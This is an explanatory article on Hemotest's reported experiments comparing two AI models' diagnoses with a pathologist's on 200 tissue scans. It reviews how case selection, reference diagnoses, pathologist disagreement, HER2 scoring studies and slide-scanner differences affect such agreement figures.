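# Comparing AI diagnoses with a pathologist's on 200 tissue scans: the Hemotest experiments reported in November 2026

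## What the Hemotest experiments did and reported

The Hemotest experiments were two comparisons of AI diagnoses with those of a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease by examining tissue. Hemotest, a Russian company that runs medical laboratories, had two AI models diagnose from scans of tissue samples. With only the images, the AI answer matched the pathologist's conclusion fully or partly in 8% of cases. Agreement rose to 30% when the researchers named the organ, and to 43% when they added clinical data, meaning what the referring doctor writes about the patient. Arina Leman, a pathologist at the company, gave these figures in an interview that the Russian state-funded news outlet RT published on 7 November 2026. She warned that it is too early to trust diagnosis fully to AI, and that a doctor must check its hypotheses and conclusions.

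Anastasia Belousova's short RT article on the interview, *Врач Лейман* (Белоусова, 2026), is the only known first-hand account of the experiments. The name Лейман in the headline is written here as Leman, and is also commonly spelled Leyman. The article mentions no publication. Hemotest appears to have released no paper, conference abstract or statement of its own, although a conference abstract may exist.

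### From tissue to written conclusion

Hemotest's 200 scans came from both biopsies and operations, the two ways tissue reaches a pathologist. In a biopsy, a doctor takes a small sample, often only a few millimetres across, to find out what a lump or an inflamed patch is. In an operation, the surgeon removes something larger, such as a length of bowel, and sends it to the laboratory to confirm the diagnosis and see how far the disease has spread.

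The laboratory then makes the tissue thin enough to see through. Майер, in *Как с помощью IT-решений увеличить эффективность работы патоморфологической лаборатории*, a presentation for the Russian pathology software company UNIM, lists the steps in order as registration, cutting, processing and embedding, sectioning, staining, and scanning. Registration links the sample to the right patient. At the cutting stage, someone chooses which pieces to examine, which may mean all of a small biopsy but only parts of a length of bowel. Processing replaces the water in the tissue with paraffin wax, producing a firm block that a fine blade can cut into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Tissue that thin is almost colourless, so technicians stain it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink.

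One patient can produce many slides, so 200 scans can come from far fewer than 200 patients. *WILSON* (2026), a study of AI-written diagnoses, started from about 1.45 million pathology cases with 10.9 million scans, or about 7.5 scans per case.

For most of the field's history, pathologists examined slides under a microscope. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Report Milestone in Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology* describes this as a practice that has changed very little in 150 years. More recently, scanners have made it possible to photograph the entire glass slide, producing a whole-slide image, or scan, that a doctor can move around in and enlarge on a screen. The files are very large. In *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer*, each pixel covered a square of tissue 0.238 micrometres wide. At that resolution, a piece of tissue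 15 millimetres square makes an image about 63,000 pixels on each side, or roughly 4 billion pixels in all, compared with perhaps 12 million in a phone photograph.

Some hospitals now work entirely from scans. MCSC's *Digital pathomorphological diagnosis of oncological diseases* describes a Moscow clinical centre that digitises every tissue specimen at 400 times magnification, so its doctors diagnose from a monitor instead of a microscope. *Un cerebro digital contra el cáncer* (Barrio, 2026) reports that the pathology service of the León hospital in northern Spain shares its biopsies in real time with other public hospitals in the region and is preparing to bring in AI. Sevim, Hajar and Sonawane (2026) describe the same expansion of digital pathology worldwide. Once a laboratory has its slides as files, it can run an AI model on them at little extra cost, so a company like Hemotest can make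 this kind of comparison using material it already has.

A pathologist's written conclusion usually contains several findings. *PathStream* (2026), a paper about an AI assistant for reading slides, prints the conclusion for a colon sample. The disease is adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland-forming cells. The tumour is moderately differentiated, meaning that its cells still partly resemble normal ones. It has grown through the whole bowel wall into the fat outside, and a plug of tumour sits in a blood vessel. An AI model that answered "adenocarcinoma of the colon" for this slide would identify the disease correctly but miss the depth of invasion and the tumour in the vessel, both of which help predict how likely the cancer is to spread.

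In a comparison study, the reference diagnosis is the conclusion that the researchers treat as correct. Agreement is the share of cases in which the AI's answer fully or partly matches the reference diagnosis, as the study defines those terms. Agreement differs from accuracy because the pathologist can be wrong. When that happens, an AI model that makes the same mistake counts as agreeing, and one that gets the case right counts as disagreeing.

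The pathologist also has the referral form, which lists the organ, the patient's age and sex, the symptoms, earlier illnesses and the reason for taking the sample. Pathologists in a laboratory chain will seldom have met the patient. Hemotest has more than 1,870 branches in over 740 cities across Russia and Central Asia, according to ComNews' *Лаборатория "Гемотест" перешла на продукты VK Tech для корпоративных коммуникаций* (2026), a piece of company publicity. The details on the form can change how a pathologist reads an image. For example, a gland-forming cancer in a liver biopsy may have started in the bile ducts or spread from the bowel, and if the form mentions bowel surgery two years earlier, the pathologist knows to examine the second possibility first.

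Specialists rely on this information too. In *Evaluation of a Probability-Based Predictive Tool on Pathologist Agreement*, four veterinary pathologists read scans of bladder tissue, first with no information about the animal and then with its basic details and history. The study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was 0.07 without the information and 0.237 with it. Both values indicate poor agreement, and some of the gain may have come from seeing the slides a second time. Still, the change was in the same direction as in Hemotest's figures.

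### The two experiments

Leman told RT that the researchers compared two AI models' answers with a pathologist's conclusions on 200 scans. In one of the two experiments, they presented the samples in three ways: the image alone, the image with the organ named, and the image with the clinical data from the referral. They digitised the slides on three scanners.

RT does not explain what the other experiment tested. A reasonable guess is that it compared the scanners, because the only other result Leman mentioned concerns them, but Белоусова does not link that result to either experiment.

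Naming the organ raised the match rate by 22 percentage points, and adding the clinical data raised it by a further 13. This does not show that the organ is more valuable information in general, because the clinical data was added second and partly repeats it. A referral that mentions a cough or a breast lump, for example, also indicates the organ. Even with both supplied, 57% of the answers did not match any part of the pathologist's conclusion. If all 200 scans were tested under all three conditions, the percentages correspond to 16, 60 and 86 matches, and a handful of cases would noticeably change the lowest figure.

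A published experiment of similar design produced an even lower score than the 8% from images alone. *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation (2026)* used animal cases and let AI agents navigate the slides in viewing software. An agent running on ChatGPT 5.0 reached the correct diagnosis in 5.7% of cases when it had only the slide. A pathologist who took the same test was right in 85.7% of cases with only the slide, and in 88.6% when also told the organ and the animal's basic details.

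RT reports no such human figure for Hemotest. In the animal study, the image held nearly everything an expert needed, so the failure was due to the agent rather than the images. In the bladder study, four experts looking at images without any history barely agreed with one another, so no model could have matched all of them. Hemotest's samples could resemble either set. Without a second pathologist reading the same scans under the same three conditions, a reader cannot tell how far the 8% reflects weak models and how far it reflects a difficult task.

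Leman also reported that the model could give different answers when the researchers scanned one sample on different devices. This is a scanner effect, a change caused by the device and not the tissue, because scanners differ in how they render colour and fine detail. RT does not report how often this happened, or how often it turned a matching answer into a wrong one.

### Leman's position

Leman told RT that AI has potential in diagnosis "as an assistant" that offers additional options to check. RT also paraphrases her as saying that a neural network could suggest hypotheses the doctor had not noticed. In her view, the doctor has to verify what the AI proposes, and the final decision "must remain with the doctor".

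Leman drew two lessons from the experiments. The first was that telling a model where a tissue sample came from and why the doctor ordered the examination can noticeably improve its answers. The second was based on the errors that remained even with this information, which she took as further proof that doctors must check an AI conclusion and compare it with the clinical picture and the examination data.

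The figures give good support to the claim that AI cannot issue diagnoses on its own, since the system failed to match the pathologist even partly in more than half of cases under the best conditions tried. They give much less support to the claim that AI can suggest things doctors miss. Testing that would require finding out who was right when the two disagreed, through further stains, a second opinion or the patient's later course. RT mentions no such follow-up. A count of agreement treats a useful hypothesis that the pathologist overlooked as a failure, the same as a mistake. The reported results also don't include a test of whether a doctor's check catches the AI's errors.

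### Details missing from the account

RT's article is a news item of a few hundred words and omits most of what a methods section would contain. The following omissions matter most for interpreting the percentages.

- RT does not name the two models or their versions. They could be general-purpose models, trained on text and images of all kinds, or pathology models, trained on tissue images to handle many organs. Software built for a single question, such as whether a prostate biopsy contains cancer, seems unlikely given the mixed material. A result for one type says little about the others.
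- The number of cases in each experiment is unknown. So are the organs and diseases, and the share of samples that were healthy.
- The 200 scans may include several scans of the same slide. At least one sample went through more than one scanner, so either the total counts some tissue more than once or the researchers had more than 200 image files. The total cannot consist entirely of slides scanned once on each of the three machines, because 200 does not divide by three. The *WILSON* team dealt with the same problem by a stated rule: for specimens scanned on two makes of scanner, they kept one chosen scan from each make and dropped the other repeats.
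- The percentages may pool both models or describe one of them. The Russian text speaks of telling "the model", in the singular, which organ the sample came from. That hints at one model, or at loose wording.
- Nobody has said what counted as partial agreement. Naming the right organ with the wrong disease might have qualified, or only a correct disease with a wrong grade. RT also gives no breakdown into full and partial matches, so the share of fully correct answers could be anywhere from zero to the published figure.
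- The grader is unknown. It may have been the same pathologist whose conclusions served as the reference diagnosis, and that person may have known how much information the model had received.
- It is unclear what the pathologist worked from: the glass slide or the scan, with or without the referral form, with or without additional stains.

It is also unclear who did the work. RT attributes it to unnamed "researchers", and Leman calls them "they" in one quotation but says "our experiment" in another.

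Other outlets picked up the story within hours without adding any facts. Lenta.ru's *Врач оценила возможность полностью полагаться на ИИ в медицинской диагностике* (2026) appeared late the same evening and credits RT. It omits that there were two experiments and that only one used the three levels of information, so its readers would assume that all 200 scans went through all three. It also refers to the algorithms' accuracy, where RT had reported agreement. *Врач Лейман* (2026), from the regional Russian news site Южный федеральный, is a close paraphrase that keeps both details Lenta.ru omits.

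The Arabic-language press picked up the interview two days later. *تحذيرات من الاعتماد الكلي على الذكاء الاصطناعي في التشخيص الطبي* (2026), from the Palestinian news agency Safa, changes "the model" to "models" in the sentence about naming the organ. It also quotes the warning against full trust in AI as Leman's own words, although RT had only paraphrased it. The 8% figure appears in several places and languages, but it always comes from this one interview.

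## Choosing the cases and the diagnosis to compare against

Before running an AI model, the people planning a comparison have to choose the cases and decide which diagnosis will count as correct. Either choice can greatly change the final percentage, even if the model stays the same. The RT article does not mention how the Hemotest researchers picked their cases.

### Which cases go into the test

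The simplest method is to take every case that reaches the laboratory over a set period, such as a year. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, recommend doing this in several countries, because laboratories differ in their patients, equipment and procedures. Consecutive cases produce a figure that applies to ordinary work, but they include few examples of rare diseases. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, consecutively collected skin lesions that doctors thought might be melanoma at eight German university hospitals. After almost two years they had 792 usable lesions, of which only 73 were non-invasive melanomas, cancers still confined to the top layer of the skin.

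Researchers who need reliable figures for an uncommon diagnosis can build a balanced set instead. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, drew 240 breast biopsies at random from a pool of 19,498, but fixed the share of each diagnosis in advance. Atypia, a pattern of abnormal cells that raises the risk of later cancer, made up 30% of their set, compared with 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in ordinary practice. The overall result of such a study describes the test set, so researchers have to recalculate it for a hospital's mix of diagnoses before applying it there.

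Some studies use only difficult cases. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 breast specialists from the United Kingdom and Ireland read ten biopsies that a local group of pathologists had already failed to agree on. Such cases are useful for finding out why experts differ, but not for estimating how often they do.

To calculate the effect of the mix, suppose an AI model matches the reference diagnosis at the same rates as the pathologists in the study by Elmore and colleagues: 87% for benign biopsies without atypia, 48% for biopsies with atypia, 84% for biopsies with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts) and 96% for invasive cancers. The table applies these rates to three sets of 100 biopsies.

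| Set | Benign | Atypia | DCIS | Invasive cancer | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to routine work | 60 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 87 |
| Balanced, as in the 2015 study | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 75 |
| Mostly difficult | 10 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 59 |

The routine mix is partly an assumption, although its shares of atypia and invasive cancer are in line with American practice. The model is the same in every row, yet its score drops by 28 points from the top row to the bottom. But case selection could produce a figure of 8% only if the set consisted largely of material on which the model nearly always failed, because an average cannot fall below the model's result on its worst group.

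The choice of cases within a diagnosis also affects the score. The American pathologists matched the reference in 81% of readings they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as difficult. Leaving out doubtful cases will therefore tend to raise a score. The organisers of REG 2025, a competition for report-writing models, left such cases out. Homeyer and colleagues advise researchers to keep damaged or unusual images if they would occur in real use. They also warn that a good average can hide much worse performance for a group of patients, with gaps of more than 20%.

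### Which diagnosis counts as correct

A single pathologist's report costs almost nothing to use because it is already in the patient's file. The pathologist usually wrote it with access to all the slides, any additional stains and the referral form. But any mistakes that one pathologist made become part of the standard the AI is compared against.

The German study gives an idea of how many mistakes there might be. Eight outside experts, with a median of 34 years' experience, read scans of all 792 lesions and basic facts about each patient. Their joint diagnosis differed from the hospital's in 118 cases, or 14.9%. In 11 of those cases all eight experts had independently given the same diagnosis, which makes an error by the hospital likely. The other 107 are less clear, because the experts did not have the additional stains that the hospital's pathologist could order.

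A panel reduces the influence of any one reader but takes considerable time. Haggenmüller and colleagues invited 18 experts; 12 started and eight finished. The three specialists on the American panel read all 240 biopsies separately, then met for four full days to resolve their disagreements.

Every panel also needs a rule for cases on which its members cannot agree, and the rule affects the result. In 72 of the German cases, no diagnosis received five of the eight votes, so the most experienced member decided alone. This member diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and did so in 37 of the 72 cases. Nearly a fifth of the 199 invasive melanomas in the reference set therefore rest on one person's judgement. A Dutch panel used a different rule in *Diagnostic impact and reproducibility of p53 immunohistochemistry in Barrett's oesophagus*, a study of a condition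 that can lead to cancer of the gullet. When the first readers did not reach a set level of agreement, four more pathologists read the slide, and the panel recorded any case still unresolved as equivocal. This avoids false certainty, but a study of AI would then need a rule for scoring a model's answer on an equivocal case.

The members of a panel can also agree on a wrong diagnosis. Elmore and colleagues note that they had no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses did. When they replaced the panel's diagnosis with the most common one in the 17 cases where the two conflicted, the results barely changed.

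A later result can provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's reading of the slide. For example, a molecular test may show that a tumour carries extra copies of a gene, or the patient may later be found to have a cancer that the first report missed. These checks are slow and often answer a narrower question than the original diagnosis. For all ten of the difficult British and Irish biopsies, the tissue that doctors removed afterwards was benign and the next yearly mammogram was normal. This makes a missed cancer unlikely, but it does not settle whether the cells in the first sample were atypical, since the biopsy may have removed all the atypical cells.

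Relying on follow-up also biases the selection of cases, because doctors order more tests when they are worried. A study restricted to patients with a later result will therefore contain more suspicious cases than usual. Treatment makes follow-up harder to interpret, since a patient who has surgery for a cancer that was never there and then stays well looks the same in the records as one whom the surgery cured.

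### How often pathologists disagree

The 2015 breast study remains a good starting point because of its size. Its 115 participants worked in ordinary practice in eight American states. Each read 60 glass slides, one per patient, knowing only the woman's age and the type of biopsy. They had no time limit and no shared written definitions. They made 6,900 diagnoses, and 75.3% matched the panel's.

The pathologists matched the panel on nearly all the invasive cancers but on fewer than half of the atypia cases. They chose a milder diagnosis than the panel in 35% of atypia readings and a more serious one in 17%. Experience helped a little. Pathologists who saw 20 or more breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five. The panel members also had trouble with atypia. Before their discussions, their individual diagnoses agreed with the eventual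 consensus in only 80% of atypia cases, compared with 97% of DCIS cases.

More recent studies of other organs and countries show a similar pattern.

- **Skin.** All eight experts in the German study agreed on 53.5% of lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Unanimity among eight people is a much stricter test than a match between two, so the lower figure is not comparable with the 75.3% for breast. For non-invasive melanoma, all eight agreed in just 10 of 73 cases.
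- **Lung.** Six pathologists in *Comparative performance of PD-L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* estimated how many tumour cells carried PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy. On scans, their kappa was 0.87 out of a possible 1 for the highest category and 0.56 for the lowest.
- **Breast, in Uganda.** For *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings*, two readers examined 100 specimens. They agreed on whether cancer was present in 85% of cases on screen and 81% on glass.

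Pathologists usually agree on clear-cut disease but less often on borderline disease, largely because the diagnostic categories divide up something that changes gradually. Two pathologists can see the same cells and put the boundary between categories in slightly different places.

A pathologist's mistakes limit how well an AI model can score when it is compared with that pathologist alone. If the pathologist is right in 85% of cases and the model is right every time, they will agree in 85% of cases. If the model is also right 85% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the pathologist's, they will agree on the right diagnosis in about 72% of cases and on the same wrong one in a few more. A model as good as the pathologist could therefore appear to be wrong in about a quarter of cases. A model trained on reports from the same laboratory could score above these limits by learning the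 laboratory's habits, including its errors.

One solution is to measure the doctors the same way as the model. In *AI Algorithm for Lung Adenocarcinoma Pattern Quantification (PATQUANT)*, 13 lung pathologists from five countries and an AI tool each identified the main growth pattern in 283 areas of tumour. The researchers compared each reader with every other reader. On average, the tool agreed with the other readers more closely than eight of the 13 pathologists did.

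Disagreement of this size cannot by itself explain the 8% agreement Hemotest reported from images alone. At best, a model is right whenever it matches the reference diagnosis and whenever the reference is wrong. If Hemotest's reference was wrong in 15% of cases, about the share that the German panel changed, a model with 8% agreement was right in at most 23%. If the reference was wrong in 25% of cases, the model was right in at most 33%.

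Hemotest also reported 43% agreement when the model had the clinical data. If the researchers used the same cases and reference diagnoses throughout, those diagnoses cannot have limited agreement to 8%. The breast and skin studies give only a rough idea of the error rate, because their readers chose among four categories, while material from many organs could require any of hundreds of diagnoses.

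### Ten AI models and three pathologists on HER2

The largest direct comparison of independently built pathology tools concerns HER2, a protein on the surface of cells that makes some breast cancers grow faster. Laboratories stain the protein, and pathologists score the staining as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+ according to how strong and complete it is around the tumour cells. Drugs that target HER2 used to be only for patients with a score of 3+, or 2+ with a positive gene test, according to Precision Medicine Online's *AI Tools Stumped By HER2-Low Breast Cancer Just Like Pathologists, Study Finds*. In 2022 and 2025, American regulators extended one of these drugs to tumours with low and very low levels of HER2, so the difference between 0 and 1+, which had mattered little, can now affect treatment.

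Friends of Cancer Research, an American non-profit, invited companies to run their models on a shared set of images. *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models*, by McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues, reports the results for 1,124 images from 733 patients, all diagnosed with breast cancer in 2021. The slides all came from one hospital laboratory in Antwerp, which used one staining method and one type of scanner. This uniformity removes two common reasons for models to differ, but it also means the results may not hold elsewhere.

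ASCO AI in Oncology's *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models* reports that the developers could not alter their models for the test and that only one of the ten models had regulatory clearance. Seven models worked from the HER2 stain, two from the ordinary haematoxylin and eosin stain, and one from both. Five needed some human involvement. Friends of Cancer Research's *Evaluating AI Agreement in HER2 Assessment Using Whole-Slide Imaging* reports that the models had no access to patient information or the pathologists' scores. Nobody reviewed the models' output before the comparison. Three breast pathologists scored the same material under the standard American guidelines.

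The team compared the readers in pairs and took the median, without treating anyone's score as correct. Only seven models used the standard four scores, so there were 21 pairs of models, 21 pairs of a model and a pathologist, and three pairs of pathologists. The percentages below come from Stewart, in *Digital and Computational Pathology Tool Harmonization (PATH) Project*.

| Question | Two models | Model and pathologist | Two pathologists |
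|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 65.1% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| 0, or anything higher | 85.6% | 84.6% | 85.1% |
| 0 or 1+, or anything higher | 79.9% | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| 3+, or anything lower | 97.3% | 96.7% | 96.6% |

The 65% agreement is close to the 70% that the pathologists reached with each other. Their small advantage is uncertain, because it comes from three people at one institution who may share habits. The 97% agreement on 3+ scores could also mislead, because only about one tumour in nine scored 3+, and a model that never gave that score would still agree with most raters nearly 90% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.86 for the same question, so the rarity of 3+ scores does not explain the agreement on strongly positive tumours.

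Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, and some of them were systematic. The team's conference poster, *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models in Assessing HER2*, gives the full results for one pair of models. The two gave the same score to 514 of 1,110 samples, or 46%. The second model scored higher than the first on 575 samples and lower on only 21. These two models mainly differed over where one score ends and the next begins. The wider results support this interpretation, because the models' counts of invasive cancer cells were close. The models were generally finding the same tumour but scoring its staining differently.

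The organisers also examined the worst disagreements. One model scored 0 and another 3+ on 32 samples. On another 17, the pathologists' scores were at least two steps apart and the models also disagreed. All the models agreed on one score and all the pathologists on another in only four samples. A pathologist re-examined these images, about 50 after allowing for overlap, and found crushed cells, staining faults and tumours that stained strongly in one area and weakly in the next. Some models had also counted benign cells or DCIS, which should not contribute to the score.

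The developers then scored the images again without knowing which images they were or how their model had scored them. Agreement generally improved where the problem had been a staining fault or DCIS. It stayed poor for samples with very few tumour cells and for Paget's disease, a cancer that grows in the skin of the nipple. Models and pathologists had the most difficulty with the same scores, 1+ and 2+, so the software is probably not the only cause of the disagreement. The study had no gene test or treatment outcome to check the scores against, so it can't show whether either group was right.

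### Diagnoses that one slide cannot give

Some answers, including the HER2 score, are not available from a standard slide. The ordinary stain does not mark the HER2 protein, so a pathologist needs the special stain to score it. A score of 2+ is still inconclusive, so the laboratory has to test the gene.

Other diagnoses also depend on additional stains. One of the eight German hospitals routinely stains suspicious pigmented lesions for two further markers and requires two pathologists to agree on every melanoma. The expert panel differed from that hospital in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the five others with enough cases to compare. The hospital's pathologists often also had findings from a microscope examination of the living skin, so the lower rate cannot be attributed to the stains alone.

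Sometimes the evidence for a diagnosis is on a slide that the AI model doesn't receive. A surgeon might remove 20 lymph nodes, of which one contains cancer. If the model receives a scan of a healthy node and answers "no tumour", its answer is correct for that scan even though the patient has cancer. Pathologists normally have several slides and can ask for deeper cuts through the tissue. The American breast study gave its participants neither option. The patient's history can be just as necessary. For instance, nobody can identify a tumour as a recurrence without knowing that the patient had one before.

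If Hemotest's pathologist used several slides or special stains to reach a conclusion and the model received only one scan, some mismatches were unavoidable. Researchers can prevent this by giving the reference pathologist only what the model receives, but that makes the reference diagnosis less reliable. It is better to keep the full diagnosis and have a second pathologist mark which parts the scan can support.

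### Images the model may already have seen

A test also loses its value if the model was trained on the same images. It may then give the right diagnosis from memory of the slide, or of features peculiar to that collection, without being able to diagnose a new patient. For this reason, Homeyer and colleagues advise against testing on published image sets. Many of those sets draw on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public American collection of tumour slides and genetic data, which developers also use for training. The risk is hard to rule out for general-purpose models, because their developers seldom publish a full list of their training data.

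Testing software on new images from the same source as its training images is not enough. Software usually divides a scan into small squares, and if researchers distribute these at random, parts of one slide can end up in both the training and test sets. Images also differ between hospitals, mainly because of staining. In work on the Atlas that Homeyer and colleagues cite, models did better than they should have when the same hospital supplied images for training and testing, and correcting the colours did not solve the problem. They advise taking test cases from patients and hospitals not used in training, using each test set only once per model, and ideally never publishing it.

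The scans probably came from Hemotest's own laboratory and had never been online, which would make contamination unlikely. Contamination would in any case raise agreement, so it cannot explain the low figures. However, outsiders cannot check results from a private set. As a compromise, Haggenmüller and colleagues released their skin images to non-commercial researchers who apply to a committee for access.

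## Scanning the slides

After choosing their cases, researchers have to scan the glass slides into image files. Leman reported, based on Hemotest's three scanners, that the choice of scanner can change an AI model's answer for the same tissue. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found the same effect in many pathology models, and that it often doesn't show up in average scores.

### How a scanner makes an image

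A slide scanner is a microscope with a camera and a motorised stage. Most devices work in roughly this order:

1. The scanner takes a small overview picture of the slide, reads the label and works out where the tissue is. Very pale tissue, such as fat, can escape detection and be missing from the final image.
2. It finds the right focus. At high magnification only a layer about a thousandth of a millimetre thick is sharp, and tissue on a slide is never quite flat. Many scanners measure the focus at a number of points and estimate it in between.
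3. It photographs the tissue through the lens, as thousands of small frames or as a set of long strips.
4. Software joins the pictures and adjusts colour, contrast and sharpness, with settings that each manufacturer chooses for itself.
5. The software compresses the image, usually by discarding detail that people hardly notice, and saves it at several sizes so that a viewer can zoom quickly. Several manufacturers have their own file formats, and converting one to another can mean compressing the image a second time.

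Scanners differ in their lenses, which affect sharpness, in their light sources, which affect contrast, and in their manufacturers' software (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, 2025). They also differ in resolution. The scanners in *Mind the Gap* (2022) produced pixels from 0.22 to 0.25 micrometres wide, so a cell nucleus 10 micrometres across would span about 45 pixels on one scanner and 40 on another.

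Researchers can remove differences in pixel size by resizing the images. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) resized every scan, so pixel size cannot explain the scanner effects they found. They had more trouble with focus. For some slides, a standard filter for blurred areas removed very different amounts from different scans, so they left the filter out of their scanner comparison.

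### Differences that arise before scanning

The way a laboratory prepares a slide also affects how the scan looks. A thicker section takes up more dye and looks darker. Colour also depends on how the laboratory preserved the tissue, how long it left the slide in each dye and which batch of dye it used. If two hospitals send their own scans, a researcher can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the scanner or from the slide preparation.

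One way to separate the effects of staining and scanning is to stain the same tissue in many ways and scan every version on every device. PLISM, a public image collection described in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026), does this for 46 types of human tissue, using 13 staining methods and seven slide scanners, for 91 combinations. Each staining method needs its own slice of tissue, so the stain comparisons use neighbouring slices, which do not contain exactly the same cells. The protocol leaves out two of the 13 methods because an overnight soak in haematoxylin made the colour unrealistically strong.

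Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, used ordinary hospital staining instead. They took one example of each of 14 soft-tissue tumours and lookalikes, cut 30 sections from each, and had 30 British hospital laboratories each stain one section per example. They then scanned the slides on three scanners. Measurements of the dye colours grouped mostly by scanner and much less by laboratory.

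Staining may still affect accuracy. In the same study, seven models learned to recognise the 14 diagnoses from slides stained at one hospital. All seven did worse on slides stained at many hospitals and scanned on the same make of scanner. For one of the better models, UNI-v2, average accuracy across the diagnoses fell from 94% to 84%. But the second set of slides came from different patients, so harder cases could account for some of the drop.

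### How traces of the device reach the answer

A pathology model divides a scan into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, which a second, smaller program uses to reach an answer. Patches that look alike should get similar numbers. But the numbers describe everything in the picture that helped during training, including colour and sharpness, and nothing in the process marks these as irrelevant. A pathologist adjusts to a pinker or slightly blurrier image. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* describes how scans from three devices differ in colour, density and noise, and notes that such differences generally do not interfere with a pathologist's reading.

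Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, give an example of how the scanner may affect a model's output. They took patches of lymph node from five Dutch hospitals, some with breast cancer and some without, and used a model called Phikon-v2 to turn them into numbers. A program then grouped the patches by similarity. The groups partly matched the hospitals but were unrelated to whether the patches contained cancer. Three of the hospitals used the same make of scanner, and their patches formed a single cloud, while the two hospitals with other scanners each had a separate one. This suggests that the scanner mattered more than the staining. Phikon-v2 is an extreme case, since it scored worst for robustness of the ten models in the study.

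That score comes from PathoROB, a public test that a German and Dutch team published in June 2026. For each patch, the test finds the patches with the most similar numbers, then counts the neighbours with the same diagnosis from a different hospital (A) and those with a different diagnosis from the same hospital (B). The robustness index is A ÷ (A + B). It is 1 if disease always outweighs the hospital in these comparisons and 0.5 if the two kinds of neighbour are equally common. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models in an earlier version of the study scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

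BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of PathoROB, reports that researchers could identify a patch's hospital from the numbers with 88% to 98% accuracy. This does no harm if the second program disregards the hospital, but it can cause errors when diagnosis and hospital are correlated in the training data. In one example, most healthy tissue came from a particular hospital, and the model labelled an obviously malignant patch from there as normal with high confidence. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, had already traced errors in identifying cancer type to the influence of images of other cancers from the same hospital.

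PathoROB does not isolate the scanner's effect, because the hospitals also cut and stained their own slides. Researchers have to scan the same slides on different scanners to do that.

### Scanning the same slides on several devices

*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) covers software that finds dividing cells in images of 200 breast cancers from four scanners. The software's F1 score, which combines missed cells and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner. The average fell to 0.325 when the software was trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from another. Each tumour was scanned on only one device, though, so the tumours differed between scanners as well.

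Thiringer and colleagues removed that uncertainty by scanning 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five devices. They tested 14 models, one of them trained only on everyday photographs. Programs built on these models predicted the tumour's grade and the status of three proteins used to guide treatment. The usual measure of success, the AUC, barely changed between scanners for most tasks. AUC is the probability that a slide with the feature gets a higher score than a slide without it, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

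The answers for individual slides were less stable. The team treated the five scanners as five raters and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for the worst combination of model and task to 0.85 for the best. Two Hamamatsu scanners of the same type gave nearly identical results, so the larger differences between scanners were not just noise from rescanning a slide.

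The AUC can stay the same while diagnoses change if scores shift between scanners. Suppose a second scanner lowers every score by 0.1. The slides stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But a slide that scored 0.55 on the first scanner scores 0.45 on the second, and a program that reports cancer above 0.5 will no longer report it. Thiringer and colleagues found similar systematic shifts between most pairs of scanners. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. The two most stable models were trained on images paired with text, but they weren't among the most accurate.

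Studies of lung cancer show the same contrast. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* reports similar AUCs for a mutation predictor on three scanners (0.870, 0.877 and 0.884). But Carloni and colleagues scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six devices, compared the scores for each specimen, and found that the spread between scanners averaged 32% to 45% of the size of the score across five models. This figure probably exaggerates the practical effect, because scores can be positive or negative, so a specimen near the dividing line has an average score close to zero and even a small spread looks large relative to it.

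A count of final answers is easier to interpret. Park, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images*, tested a finished product from the same company, Lunit, on 323 slides with the same six scanners. At least five of the scanners led to the same prediction in 90.4% of cases. For the rest, roughly one slide in ten, at most four did. The product combines several models and was trained on scans from a range of devices, so it already had some protection against differences between scanners.

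Prostate grading appears steadier across scanners. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three models graded the same slides from three scanners. Most slides got the same grade every time, and most of the rest moved by one step. Agreement between scanners averaged 0.905 to 0.956 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences much more heavily than small ones. Kappa can therefore be high even when a fair number of slides move by one step, and a move between the second and third of the five grade groups can affect treatment.

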